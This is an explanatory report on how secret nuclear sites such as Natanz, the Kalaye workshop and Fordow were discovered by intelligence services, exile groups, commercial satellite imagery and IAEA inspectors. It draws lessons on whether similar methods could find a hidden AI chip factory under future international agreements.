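# How Secret Nuclear Sites Were Discovered, and Whether the Same Methods Would Find a Hidden Chip Factory

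## What counts as a secret nuclear site, and what can give one away?

Between 2002 and 2024 the world learned of four nuclear efforts that governments had hidden: Iran's uranium-enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, and North Korea's enrichment plants. How they were found now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) as well. Researchers have begun drafting international agreements on AI, most of which would control the specialised chips it runs on. A country that wanted to cheat might build a chip factory in secret.

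A nuclear site counts as undeclared when a state was required to report it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, and did not. States hide many other buildings, and doing so is not an offence in itself. The duty to report nuclear sites comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which members without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspections for checking that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

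### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb depends on. Enrichment raises that share. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (National Research Council, 2005) reports that a typical plant turns 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium into 4 kilograms enriched to 90 percent and 996 kilograms of leftovers. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a first weapon, so one bomb takes about six tonnes of natural uranium.

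Uranium is now usually enriched with gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall. This leaves the gas nearer the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. A pipe carries that gas to the next machine, and the process repeats through linked groups of centrifuges called cascades. A plant needs thousands of centrifuges because each one does very little enrichment, but each also uses very little electricity.

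A centrifuge plant can be small and use little power. The Council's example plant makes enough enriched uranium for ten bombs a year, or 250 kilograms. Each kilogram takes about 200 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, so the plant needs 50,000 units a year. At 5 units per machine per year, that requires 10,000 centrifuges. At 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, the plant draws a little under 300 kilowatts on average. It fits on roughly 10,000 square metres of floor, and many ordinary commercial buildings are as large and use as much power.

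A less ambitious state could build a much smaller plant. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp judged secret centrifuge programmes enormously difficult to detect. His estimate, quoted by Milan (2025) in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, shows why: a plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

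Plutonium production is harder to hide than centrifuge enrichment. Plutonium forms in a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Congressional Research Service, 2019) notes that it must then be separated chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a core built around graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons, and few other buildings contain anything like it. The National Research Council estimated that a reactor making ten bombs' worth of plutonium a year would produce about 250 megawatts of heat, some 800 times the power that the centrifuge plant uses. The operator has to release that heat into water or air, where infrared satellites can detect it. The Council considered hiding such production practically impossible.

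That conclusion applies to a running reactor. Before start-up, the reactor produces no heat to detect, and an outside observer has only the construction site as evidence.

Air sampling is also better at detecting reprocessing plants than centrifuge plants. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. A 1999 IAEA study, which the Council summarised, estimated that 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East could detect a small reprocessing plant across 85 percent of the places most likely to hold one. For a centrifuge plant, the figure was about 2 percent. A centrifuge plant that produces 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year might release a gram of it, or as little as a hundredth of a gram.

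### What a state must report, and when

A state under safeguards must report its nuclear material and the design of its facilities to the IAEA, and let inspectors in to check both. Code 3.1 of a technical annex sets the deadline for submitting a new plant's design information, and Iran and the IAEA have argued about that deadline for nearly two decades.

*Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility* (Acton, 2009) describes how the reporting rule changed. The 1976 version told states to report a new facility normally no later than 180 days before it was due to receive nuclear material. That left inspectors too little time to prepare, so in the early 1990s the IAEA began requiring states to report a facility as soon as they decide to build it. A government that builds a plant and installs every centrifuge before telling the IAEA is therefore in breach of the modified rule from the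 start, whereas the 1976 version allowed this as long as the government reported the plant six months before the first uranium arrived.

Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003 but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. When the plant near Qom, now known as Fordow, became public in 2009, President Ahmadinejad called it perfectly legal.

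Acton answered that if construction began before March 2007, as the United States said, Iran broke a rule it still accepted. Even if the decision to build came later, Iran could not drop the rule alone, because its safeguards agreement requires both sides to agree to changes in the annex. As for ratification, Iran's parliament had never ratified the original annex either, and Iran had amended the annex on other points without asking parliament. Acton's argument seems right, and the IAEA took the same view of the law.

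The agency won the argument but still isn't getting the information. Iran later applied the modified code again, then stopped on 23 February 2021. The IAEA's June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), describes Iran as the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified code. The agency's Board of Governors then passed a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, stressing that no state can suspend its agreement unilaterally. In September four governments complained that Iran was still ignoring the code while developing new facilities, in a statement the UK government published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026).

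A separate agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared as nuclear. Iran also stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. The IAEA says that without it, the agency cannot offer credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear activities.

Inspectors may not know where a plant is even after a country declares it. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel's bombing campaign began that day instead. In November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

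### How a site comes to light

A discovery channel is a kind of source that reveals a site. The most familiar is satellite imagery, which works well for sites that look distinctive, such as reactors and uranium mines. It works poorly for a centrifuge hall, which can look like a warehouse, unless someone already knows where to look.

Foreign purchases can hint at a secret nuclear programme. A country that cannot make every part of a centrifuge has to buy some abroad, and the orders, shipments and payments leave records. These records often reveal that a programme exists well before anyone knows where it is. Intercepted phone calls and messages can provide similar hints.

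People can also give a site away, including defectors, travellers, employees, and exile groups with relatives or sympathisers at home. The National Research Council estimated that even an experienced state would need several hundred people for a secret weapons programme. South Africa's programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life, but never more than 300 at once. One of them talking could be enough to expose the programme. A government can screen its staff and tell each worker as little as possible, but it can't be certain that all of them will stay quiet.

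Environmental sampling is very effective at close range but much less so at long range. An inspector can wipe a wall with filter paper, and a laboratory can tell from a few particles whether anyone has enriched uranium there. For long-range detection, *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016), a review article, found that nobody had yet deployed a robust system, and concluded that simple countermeasures would probably force long-term verification to rely on other methods.

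Inspectors mostly start with tips from others. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, national intelligence agencies usually volunteer tips, and the IAEA adds its own limited information before investigating the suspect site. The original safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker found no known major failure where the Additional Protocol also applied, but that finding can't account for plants that nobody has found.

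Discovering a secret site takes four steps, and these channels help with different ones. Someone has to suspect that a programme exists (alert), find the site (locate), work out what it is for (identify), and prove it to others (confirm).

An invented case shows how alert, location, identification and confirmation fit together. In January 2030 a country starts tunnelling into a hillside. The alert comes in March 2031, when a licensing official abroad notices that a small trading firm with no factory has ordered 2,000 frequency converters, which can drive centrifuge motors but also have ordinary industrial uses. By October an intelligence service has located the site by following the shipment to a valley, where satellite photographs show a new road and a tunnel mouth. The site could still be an ammunition store. In June 2032 the service identifies it, after an engineer who worked inside describes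 pipework that fits centrifuge cascades. The service's government tells no one, partly to protect the engineer. In January 2034 an exile group names the site at a press conference. Inspectors get in that May, take wipe samples and find particles of enriched uranium, which gives everyone else confirmation.

Real cases don't always follow this order, and a search can stall at any step. Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes a search in North Korea that had stalled at the first step. Reports of a centrifuge effort dated from 2002, but no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged by July 2008. At Isfahan, the IAEA knows what the plant is for because Iran said so, but it cannot find the plant.

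### Why each discovery needs two dates

Detection lag is the time from the start of construction until at least one foreign government has identified the site. Disclosure lag is the time from the start of construction until the site is publicly exposed. In the invented case, the detection lag is two years and five months, and the disclosure lag is four years. Someone relying only on newspapers would date the discovery nineteen months too late and give the exile group all the credit.

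Governments have good reason to withhold what they know, because publishing a photograph or a detail of pipework can expose the person or satellite that supplied it. The National Research Council thought this problem manageable, since a government asking for an inspection could often use commercial satellite pictures in place of the secret evidence. Iran's safeguards agreement also restricts the IAEA, which may not pass on what it learns under the agreement, apart from specific information that its Board and relevant staff need.

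The Council's reading of history also suggests that official knowledge is well ahead of public knowledge. It found that in every known case up to 2005, US intelligence had learned of a foreign weapons programme relatively early and had identified key production sites before they made much material. But analysts could identify a site and still misjudge how soon it would operate. Two years before China's first nuclear test, US analysts identified the enrichment plant at Lanzhou that would supply the uranium for it, but they then judged that the plant would not operate for another three years.

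The date of a press conference is also easier to check than the date when an intelligence service became sure of something. The second date usually comes from officials speaking afterwards, and they may prefer to look as if they knew early.

### Why anyone would search for a hidden chip factory

A fab is a factory that makes semiconductor chips on silicon wafers. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns, and the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Owning a fab is normal, because fabs make chips for phones and cars as well as for AI. An undeclared fab would violate an agreement only if the agreement required states to report their fabs.

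No such agreement is in force, but detailed drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states put every cluster of AI chips above a low cut-off in declared, monitored facilities. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and production would stop at any plant where they could not do so. One stated aim is to prevent unmonitored supply chains.

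A secret fab would defeat chip monitoring because its chips would never be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, pointed out that if every new chip is monitored, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. A hidden fab would force them to keep searching. The same difference exists between a hidden stock of enriched uranium and a hidden plant that keeps making more. Scher and colleagues noted that AI chips typically last a few years, while the capacity to manufacture them can keep producing for many.

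Koopmanschap and Barten judged covert production of frontier AI chips infeasible today because the factories are too large and complex, and they expected that to hold for some years. They also warned that it would become easier if dangerous AI came to need less computing power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a covert chip supply chain as very difficult to build and suggests that regulation and whistleblowers might suffice to catch one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) still proposes watching industrial development for new chip factories. These are expert judgements about something no state is known to have tried, whereas the evidence on secret enrichment plants includes actual discoveries.

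## Who discovered Natanz, and how?

Natanz is the best known of those discoveries. American intelligence had very probably found the site by the time an Iranian exile group, which is usually credited with the discovery, named it publicly at a press conference in Washington on 14 August 2002. Israeli officials now say that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, found it in 2000.

### What governments knew before August 2002

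Construction seems to have begun in 2000. The Carnegie Endowment's *Iran's Natanz Facility* (2003) gives that year, and the exiles said in August 2002 that work had started two years before. The two may not be independent, since the exiles' account had been public for more than eight months when Carnegie published.

By late 2001, American analysts suspected that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Mark Hibbs, who covered the nuclear trade for the newsletter *Nuclear Fuel*, wrote on 23 December 2002 that, according to Western officials, analysts at US intelligence agencies and national laboratories had been growing surer of this for about a year. The analysts relied partly on high-resolution reconnaissance images, which were supported by information about Iran's purchases. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), by the arms-control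 scholar Jeffrey Lewis, quotes Hibbs's article at length.

Hibbs's sources also said that about six months earlier the United States had given the IAEA a limited amount of this information, including the exact coordinates of both sites. A handful of agency staff in Vienna then checked the coordinates against commercial satellite photographs. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, put the reported briefing nearly three months before the press conference, which means the second half of May. Hibbs's "six months" points to June, a difference small enough to be explained by rounding.

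The public still knew nothing about the site in the summer of 2002, but if these accounts are right, one government had already located it and was fairly sure of its purpose, and the inspectors had a map reference.

### What the exiles said

The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) was a Paris-based opposition organisation that the US State Department then listed as a terrorist group. Its American spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, named Natanz and Arak. His prepared text survives, and much of the later argument depends on it.

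Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, placed the Natanz site on the old Kashan–Natanz highway, opposite the village of Deh-Zireh, 40 kilometres south-east of Kashan. He said Iran's Atomic Energy Organization was disguising the work as a project to fight the spread of the desert. He named two construction companies that he said would finish the buildings within three months, with the technical equipment to follow. He described a row with the governor's office in Kashan, which had received no information about the project, and said even the province's deputy governor-general couldn't get inside. He also identified Kala-Electric as a front company that handled the project's equipment, and gave its director's name and its street address in Tehran.

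He did not say in that text what Natanz was for, and the word "enrichment" doesn't appear in it. But Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), published the next day, reported NCRI officials as saying that Natanz was a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory. The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002), a longer paper dated 1 December, likewise said the site was built to produce nuclear fuel and supply reactors. By then the group could also describe two halls of about 2.5 hectares each, eight metres underground and protected by 2.5 metres of concrete.

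Lewis counts "fuel production" as a plain mistake, which is a little harsh. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, so enrichment is one step in producing their fuel, and the phrase could loosely cover it. Others took the NCRI to mean fuel fabrication, the later step in which a factory turns uranium into finished reactor fuel, and on that reading the group was wrong. Either way, the exiles told the public in August where the site was, but not that Iran was building a centrifuge plant there. Someone else had to work that out.

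### How analysts recognised an enrichment plant

The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a private research group in Washington, did that work in public. Its analysts used the NCRI's rough directions to search the archive of DigitalGlobe, which sold satellite pictures, and bought an image of Natanz taken on 16 September 2002. They released their findings on 12 December, and CNN broadcast the pictures the same day. The Congressional Research Service later wrote that the NCRI had unveiled satellite photographs in August. That appears to be a mistake, since Jafarzadeh mentioned none in his text and ISIS describes finding the site afterwards.

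ISIS concluded from the image of Arak alone that Iran was building a heavy-water plant there, but for Natanz it relied on the image plus "other sources", which it didn't name. It judged a fuel fabrication plant unlikely and an enrichment plant possible, and thought the nature of the buildings made gas centrifuges the most likely enrichment method. The next morning, in CNN's *Is Iran Getting Ready to Build Nuclear Weapons?* (2002), Corey Hinderstein of ISIS likewise spoke only of an enrichment facility "possibly using gas centrifuges". Lewis credits her with being the first to identify the plant correctly in public.

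Three months later, Albright and Hinderstein (2003) published a fuller analysis of the images in *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*. The two largest underground structures each measured about 190 by 170 metres and had very thick walls. The shape of the vehicle entrance seemed to protect the halls from a direct bomb hit. Six large buildings stood above ground inside a separate security fence. They had no exhausts or skylights, and each pair had its own air-conditioning system.

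The protection suggested that Iran expected someone to bomb the site, which would be odd for an ordinary factory. From the combined floor area of 60,000 square metres, Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the plant could hold about 50,000 centrifuges, allowing roughly one square metre per machine and leaving some space over. At up to 5 separative work units per machine, the plant could produce up to 250,000 units a year, five times the capacity of the National Research Council's ten-bombs-a-year example plant.

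The same calculation partly supported Iran's claim that Natanz was for civilian use. Iran said it wanted 6,000 megawatts of nuclear power within two decades, and the reactors would need about 600,000 units a year. Natanz was too small to fuel those reactors, though much bigger than a weapons programme alone would need. Albright and Hinderstein acknowledged that its size fitted a civilian purpose, but noted that a small fraction of its capacity would be enough for several bombs.

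Albright and Hinderstein labeled each building confidently, but they wrote three weeks after inspectors had walked through the site and seen centrifuges, so the labels were not predictions from the photographs. The September image showed no centrifuges. Thick walls and big halls narrow down what a site could be for, but ISIS's unnamed sources may have done much of the identifying.

The timing of the picture also helped, because in September the underground halls were still open to the sky and the thickness of their walls was visible. A second image, from February 2003, showed a roof over nearly all of the smaller service building between the halls, and the road that had run down into the excavation was mostly underground. A first picture taken a few years later would have shown far less.

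### Who found it first?

The NCRI says it discovered Natanz through research by its own committee and through the People's Mojahedin, an allied movement with a network inside Iran. The best evidence for this is the August text, which contains details a satellite couldn't pick up, such as a quarrel with the governor's office and the name of a front company's director. Kala-Electric, a company named in the text, turned out to be real and important. John Negroponte, a former US director of national intelligence, also gave the claim some support when he told PBS that sources inside Iran opposed to the regime had revealed the enrichment work, and the NCRI put out a press release about his statement. *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz* (Lewis, 2007) points out that Negroponte didn't hold that post until 2005.

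The group's record was mixed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the People's Mojahedin identified two nuclear sites as secret in 1992, but they were the locations of abandoned French and Russian power-reactor projects.

Lewis's case that the Americans discovered Natanz rests mainly on Hibbs, whose sources were anonymous officials with a motive to say they had known all along. Lewis also cites statements from officials with the same motive. George Tenet, the CIA director, said in 2004 that it was "flat wrong" to say Natanz had surprised US intelligence, and in 2005 officials told *Newsweek* that the exiles' major revelations had all reached policymakers earlier in classified reports.

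Better support comes from the IAEA, which received the briefing. According to Lewis, IAEA head Mohamed ElBaradei confirmed to the Associated Press in December 2002 that the agency had received the information about six months earlier. When Washington publicly accused Iran that same month, ElBaradei said "This is not a surprise to us", according to the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran* (2003). Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department at the time, also dates the briefing to before the press conference, though he and Gerami write that it "reportedly" took place.

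ElBaradei's remarks to reporters seem a better guide to when the agency learned of Iran's fuel-cycle facilities than his statement to the IAEA Board in March 2003. According to an IAEA record of that meeting, he said that information about the facilities had come to the agency's knowledge in September 2002, which, taken literally, rules out a briefing in May or June. But Iran itself first gave the agency some information that September, and an official speaking for the record might well date his knowledge from then rather than from a confidential tip.

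The Christian Science Monitor wrote that Israeli intelligence was widely believed to have passed the evidence to the exiles, but named no source for this. ProPublica gave a more detailed account in August 2025, after interviewing ten present and former Israeli intelligence officials. According to ProPublica, the Mossad discovered in 2000 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Natanz and tipped off an Iranian dissident group, which went public two years later. The officials spoke anonymously, about 25 years after the event, for an article largely about the Mossad's successes. ProPublica didn't name the group or cite a document.

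Lewis also thinks that someone leaked the information to the NCRI, though he cites no source for this. He takes the group's confusion about the plant's purpose as a sign that its knowledge was second-hand. It could equally mean that the informants knew about the building but not the machines. A contractor or local official would know about the road, the cover story and the dispute in Kashan, but might not know what was going into the halls. If the Mossad did supply the tip, either it left out the plant's purpose, which was the most important fact, or the exiles got it wrong.

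These accounts are compatible. Israel could have found the site in 2000 and the United States in 2001, and the NCRI could have had both a foreign tip and its own people in Iran. There is good evidence that US intelligence knew about the site before the press conference. The only evidence that Israel found it in 2000 is a claim by interested parties, which may be true. It is still unknown who told the NCRI.

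### What publicity added

If the US government and the IAEA already had the coordinates, Gerami and Goldschmidt's account explains most of what the press conference achieved. Member states had been briefing the IAEA about possible undeclared activity in Iran since the early 1990s, but inspectors couldn't check a suspected site unless Iran gave them physical access. A secret tip gave the agency a reason to request access, but made the request awkward.

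After August 2002, ElBaradei could cite press reports when he asked Iran about Natanz, so he did not need to mention any government's intelligence. That September he met Gholamreza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, at the IAEA's annual conference. According to the IAEA's June 2003 report, *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, he asked whether Iran was building a large underground nuclear facility at Natanz, as the media had reported. Aghazadeh gave him some information about Iran's plans and agreed to a visit.

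Commercial pictures also let American officials discuss the site publicly without releasing secret ones. On the day of the press conference, a State Department spokesman declined to comment because the accusations involved intelligence matters, the Arms Control Association reported. On 13 December, once the commercial pictures were on television, the department's Richard Boucher described a service road and perhaps three large underground structures, and said that Iran had been caught building a secret site where it could make bomb material.

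The IAEA had planned to visit in October 2002, but Iran postponed the visit more than once and denied having any hidden nuclear activities. Iran received ElBaradei on 21 and 22 February 2003, six months after the press conference. He saw a nearly finished pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings installed, and a commercial-scale plant, still under construction, that would hold over 50,000. During the visit, Iran declared both plants to the agency for the first time and accepted the modified reporting code.

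It is unclear whether Iran broke any rule by hiding Natanz. The old rule still applied, which required Iran to declare a plant 180 days before putting nuclear material into it. Carnegie concluded that if Iran had put no uranium into the machines, its silence was not a violation. When the IAEA listed Iran's reporting failures in June 2003, it left out the construction of Natanz. But Iran fed uranium gas into the first pilot-plant centrifuge on 25 June 2003. On that schedule, the deadline would have fallen in late December 2002, two months before Iran declared the plant.

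### From Natanz to a workshop in Tehran

The clear breach was at a much smaller site, the Kalaye Electric Company's workshop in Tehran. In February 2003 the inspectors asked about the workshop, citing open-source information that Iran might have enriched uranium there. They didn't name the source, but Jafarzadeh had given out the company's name and address six months earlier. On 20 February, the eve of ElBaradei's visit, the NCRI held another press conference, this time about an enrichment project near the capital. It said Iran had registered the project as a watch factory, as Baragona (2003) reported for Voice of America. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed to Disclose Its Atomic Steps, Agency Says* later reported that Kalaye had the same cover, so the NCRI may have been describing the same place.

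Iran admitted that it had made centrifuge parts at the Kalaye workshop. It insisted that it had never tested a centrifuge with nuclear material there or anywhere else in Iran, and that its engineers had relied on simulations. A state must legally declare a facility that separates uranium isotopes, but not a factory that makes centrifuge parts. So the agency had no automatic right to take samples, and had to ask Iran to allow it as a gesture of transparency. Iran replied that such visits and sampling were compulsory only under the Additional Protocol, which it hadn't accepted.

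It took the inspectors six months to get samples from the workshop. In March, Iran let them into part of the site but kept one building closed, saying that it was used for storage and that nobody had the keys. In May they saw the whole site but could take no samples. Iran refused sampling again in July, then allowed it during a visit from 9 to 12 August. On that visit the inspectors noticed "considerable modification of the premises", according to the IAEA's August 2003 report. The *Los Angeles Times* described missing walls and extensive repainting. Iran said it was converting a storage facility into a laboratory. The agency warned that the changes might affect the accuracy of its samples.

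The renovation at Kalaye did not remove all the evidence against Iran's account. On 16 September the IAEA told Iran that swipes taken there contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in its declared stocks.

By then, two other lines of evidence suggested secret tests. Centrifuge experts working for the agency had concluded that Iran could not have reached the level of technology at Natanz from published information and computer simulations alone, without running uranium gas through the machines. A US official told the Arms Control Association that Iran's explanation was "extremely implausible". Inspectors had also found 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas missing from two small cylinders that Iran had imported in 1991 without reporting them, a loss Iran blamed on leaking valves.

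In a letter dated 21 October, Iran abandoned its earlier account and admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with the missing gas between 1999 and 2002. It said that it had reached an enrichment level of 1.2 percent. Earlier in October, Iran had told inspectors that it had scrapped the test machines, but at the end of the month it presented them at Natanz. The IAEA's November 2003 report concluded that Iran should have declared Kalaye as an enrichment facility.

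The publicity gave Iran warning before inspectors took samples at Kalaye. Iran dismantled the test equipment there at the end of 2002, a few months after the NCRI named the company in Washington. The exposure may not have been the reason, since Iran was already moving its centrifuge work from Kalaye to Natanz that year, according to NTI's *Natanz Enrichment Complex*. But a year passed between the press conference and the first swipe sample, and Iran rebuilt the premises during that time.

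The particles showed that Iran's declarations were incomplete and helped force the admission about testing, but they did not show that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. Iran said the particles had come in on imported centrifuge parts. This was plausible because Iran had bought parts through the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and another country's enriched uranium could have contaminated them. In early 2006 the IAEA was still investigating where the low-enriched particles and some of the highly enriched ones had come from.

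## How was Fordow found before it began enriching uranium?

American, British and French intelligence services found Fordow by noticing a guarded tunnel in a mountain near the city of Qom. They watched it for at least three years before they were confident, in 2009, that Iran was building a centrifuge plant inside. Iran started enriching uranium there in December 2011, according to NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)*, more than two years after inspectors first walked through the plant.

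### A tunnel on a military base

The site is about 20 kilometres north of Qom, on a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. A commercial satellite picture from February 2000 shows no tunnel entrances in the mountain. A picture from June 2004 shows two, both covered, with a heap of excavated earth nearby. Little has changed in pictures from March 2005 and January 2006. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, which Brannan wrote for ISIS after the plant became public, compiles these pictures, two of which came from Google Earth. The tunnel was visible in commercial satellite pictures, but Iran had tunnels on many military bases, and nothing about this one suggested centrifuges.

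The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), the exile group that had named Natanz, held a press conference in Paris in December 2005. There, the NCRI's Mohammad Mohaddessin said that Iran was hiding nuclear work in tunnels at 14 or more sites near Tehran, Isfahan and Qom, according to the group's *Iran Hides Nuclear Facilities* (2005). Four years later the group claimed credit for exposing Fordow. In *Iranian Resistance Unveiled Mullahs' Nuclear Site at Qom in 2005* (2009), it quoted Mohaddessin's description of a complex "near Qom close to the salt lake", begun in 2000, and complained that the IAEA had ignored its call for an inspection.

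This claim is much less specific than the one about Natanz, for which the group named the highway, the nearest village and the contractors. An inspector who knew only that there were tunnels near a salt lake would have had a lot of ground to search. The group says it gave the IAEA further details in private, and those may have been more specific.

Western governments were looking for a second plant because they expected one. Inspectors had been at Natanz since 2003 and would notice if Iran made weapons-grade uranium there, so if Iran wanted the option of a bomb, it would do better to build a secret plant elsewhere. A US official gave this reasoning in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) and said that "not surprisingly, we found one".

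Officials have given different years for the discovery. Some told the *Washington Post*, in a story the International Reporting Project republished as *Iranian site prompts U.S. to rethink assessment*, that they had studied the site since at least 2004. TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* gives 2006, when the CIA noticed Iran moving an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. Both could be right if the tunnels were already among many suspicious sites and the missiles made them a higher priority. A *Guardian* report, reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site*, supports that reading. Western officials told the *Guardian* that analysts saw heavy excavation while trying to work out what the missiles were protecting. The analysts then began checking the site more often, though it was still one of several they were watching.

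So Iran's effort to protect the plant helped reveal it. But the journalist Gareth Porter pointed out in *U.S. Story on Iran Nuke Facility Doesn't Add Up* (Global Issues, 2009) that missiles guard many Iranian military sites. The battery suggested that the mountain held something important, but analysts still had to find out what it was.

### How the tunnel became a centrifuge plant

Analysts argued about the site for some time. Roland Jacquard, a security consultant in Paris, told TIME that some thought it had to be nuclear, while others warned that it could be a decoy to distract the West from the real plant.

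Intercepted messages seem to have done more than photographs to settle the question. According to the *Washington Post* story, they revealed that Iran planned to install only 3,000 centrifuges. The services also learned how much electricity the plant would use. A retired US intelligence official said many sources had supplied data "beyond the visible light spectrum", meaning more than pictures. Jacquard said the Americans also used material from infiltrated Iranian computers, though he was an outsider and may have heard this second-hand.

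A plant with 3,000 centrifuges was too small to keep a power reactor fueled but large enough to make material for a bomb. Natanz was meant to hold about 54,000, enough to refuel the power reactor at Bushehr regularly. Intelligence analysts calculated that Fordow would need at least 20 years to produce one year's fuel for a typical large reactor, even with better machines than those at Natanz. A bomb takes far less enrichment work. In the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility*, a set of prepared answers from September 2009, American intelligence agencies estimated that the plant could make about one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. They acknowledged that Iran could also use it for centrifuge research.

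Accounts differ on when the services became sure. The *Washington Post*'s sources said that a series of breakthroughs had confirmed the plant's purpose by 2008. The prepared answers dated "high confidence" to early 2009, TIME wrote that little doubt remained by that spring, and the *Guardian* reported that the three services corroborated their information that summer. These dates may describe different stages of one process. The services could have learned of Iran's plans first and then waited to see whether the building matched. In early 2009 Iran was installing the infrastructure that centrifuges need, which would have made the match much clearer.

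The official at the White House briefing explained the delay by saying that such a facility "could have multiple uses" at an early stage, so the United States waited until the construction "caught up" with the intent. But he also claimed that American intelligence had information "from the very beginning" that Iran intended to build a covert centrifuge plant.

That second claim is hard to reconcile with the US National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007, in which the country's intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iran's covert enrichment work had probably stopped in 2003 and probably had not restarted by mid-2007. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Waiting for Answers on Fordo*, reasoned that either the United States did not know what Iran was building, or Iran started building after the estimate came out. The first explanation seems much more likely, since satellite pictures show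 work under way by June 2007. American analysts probably became suspicious of the site in 2006 and identified it in 2008 or 2009, and the official made the suspicion sound firmer than it was.

In June 2025, after American bombers had struck Fordow, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described how an American officer had come to study the site (U.S. Department of Defense, *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman*, 2025). The officer worked at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's experts on deeply buried targets. In 2009, Caine said, someone took him into a vault and showed him photographs and highly classified intelligence about what looked like a major construction project in the mountains of Iran. He and a colleague studied it for more than 15 years, tracking the geology, the rubble Iran dug out, the ventilation shafts, the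 electrical systems and the equipment going in and out.

Caine said the pair knew "from the very first days" what the place was for, but they did not discover it. The CIA had been watching it for about three years by then. The pair's study led to the development of the bomb that the United States eventually dropped on the site. Caine's account fits with Washington becoming confident enough in 2009 to start planning around an enrichment plant.

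Much about the sources is still secret. At the White House briefing, officials refused to say which of the three countries had found the site first, or in what year. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told TIME that the agency had carried out covert operations "into that area" in 2009, but did not say what they were. None of these officials described an informant inside the programme. Still, the US talking points, *Public Points for Qom Disclosure*, claim that only the most senior people in Iran's Atomic Energy Organization knew about the site. No satellite could establish that, so unless the claim was partly guesswork, the Americans must have been reading or hearing what Iranian officials told one another, or talking to someone who knew them.

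### Five days in September 2009

During the summer of 2009, the White House asked for a joint briefing with Britain and France, to be ready by the third week of September. TIME reported that the White House saw the plant as leverage in talks with Iran, and that President Obama would reveal the site at the United Nations if Iran refused to come. The Europeans wanted to expose it immediately. Then Iran agreed to meet in Geneva on 1 October, which made going public awkward. "We would have been accused of torpedoing the process," a Western diplomat told the *Guardian*.

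Iran wrote to the IAEA first, on Monday 21 September, saying that it had decided to build a new pilot enrichment plant and that construction was under way. It said the plant would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent and promised more information "in an appropriate and due time", according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. The IAEA told the Americans about the letter. On Tuesday night Obama and his aides debated how much intelligence to share, Fox News reported, and on Wednesday he told Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, about the plant. The three intelligence services briefed the IAEA in technical detail in Vienna on Thursday.

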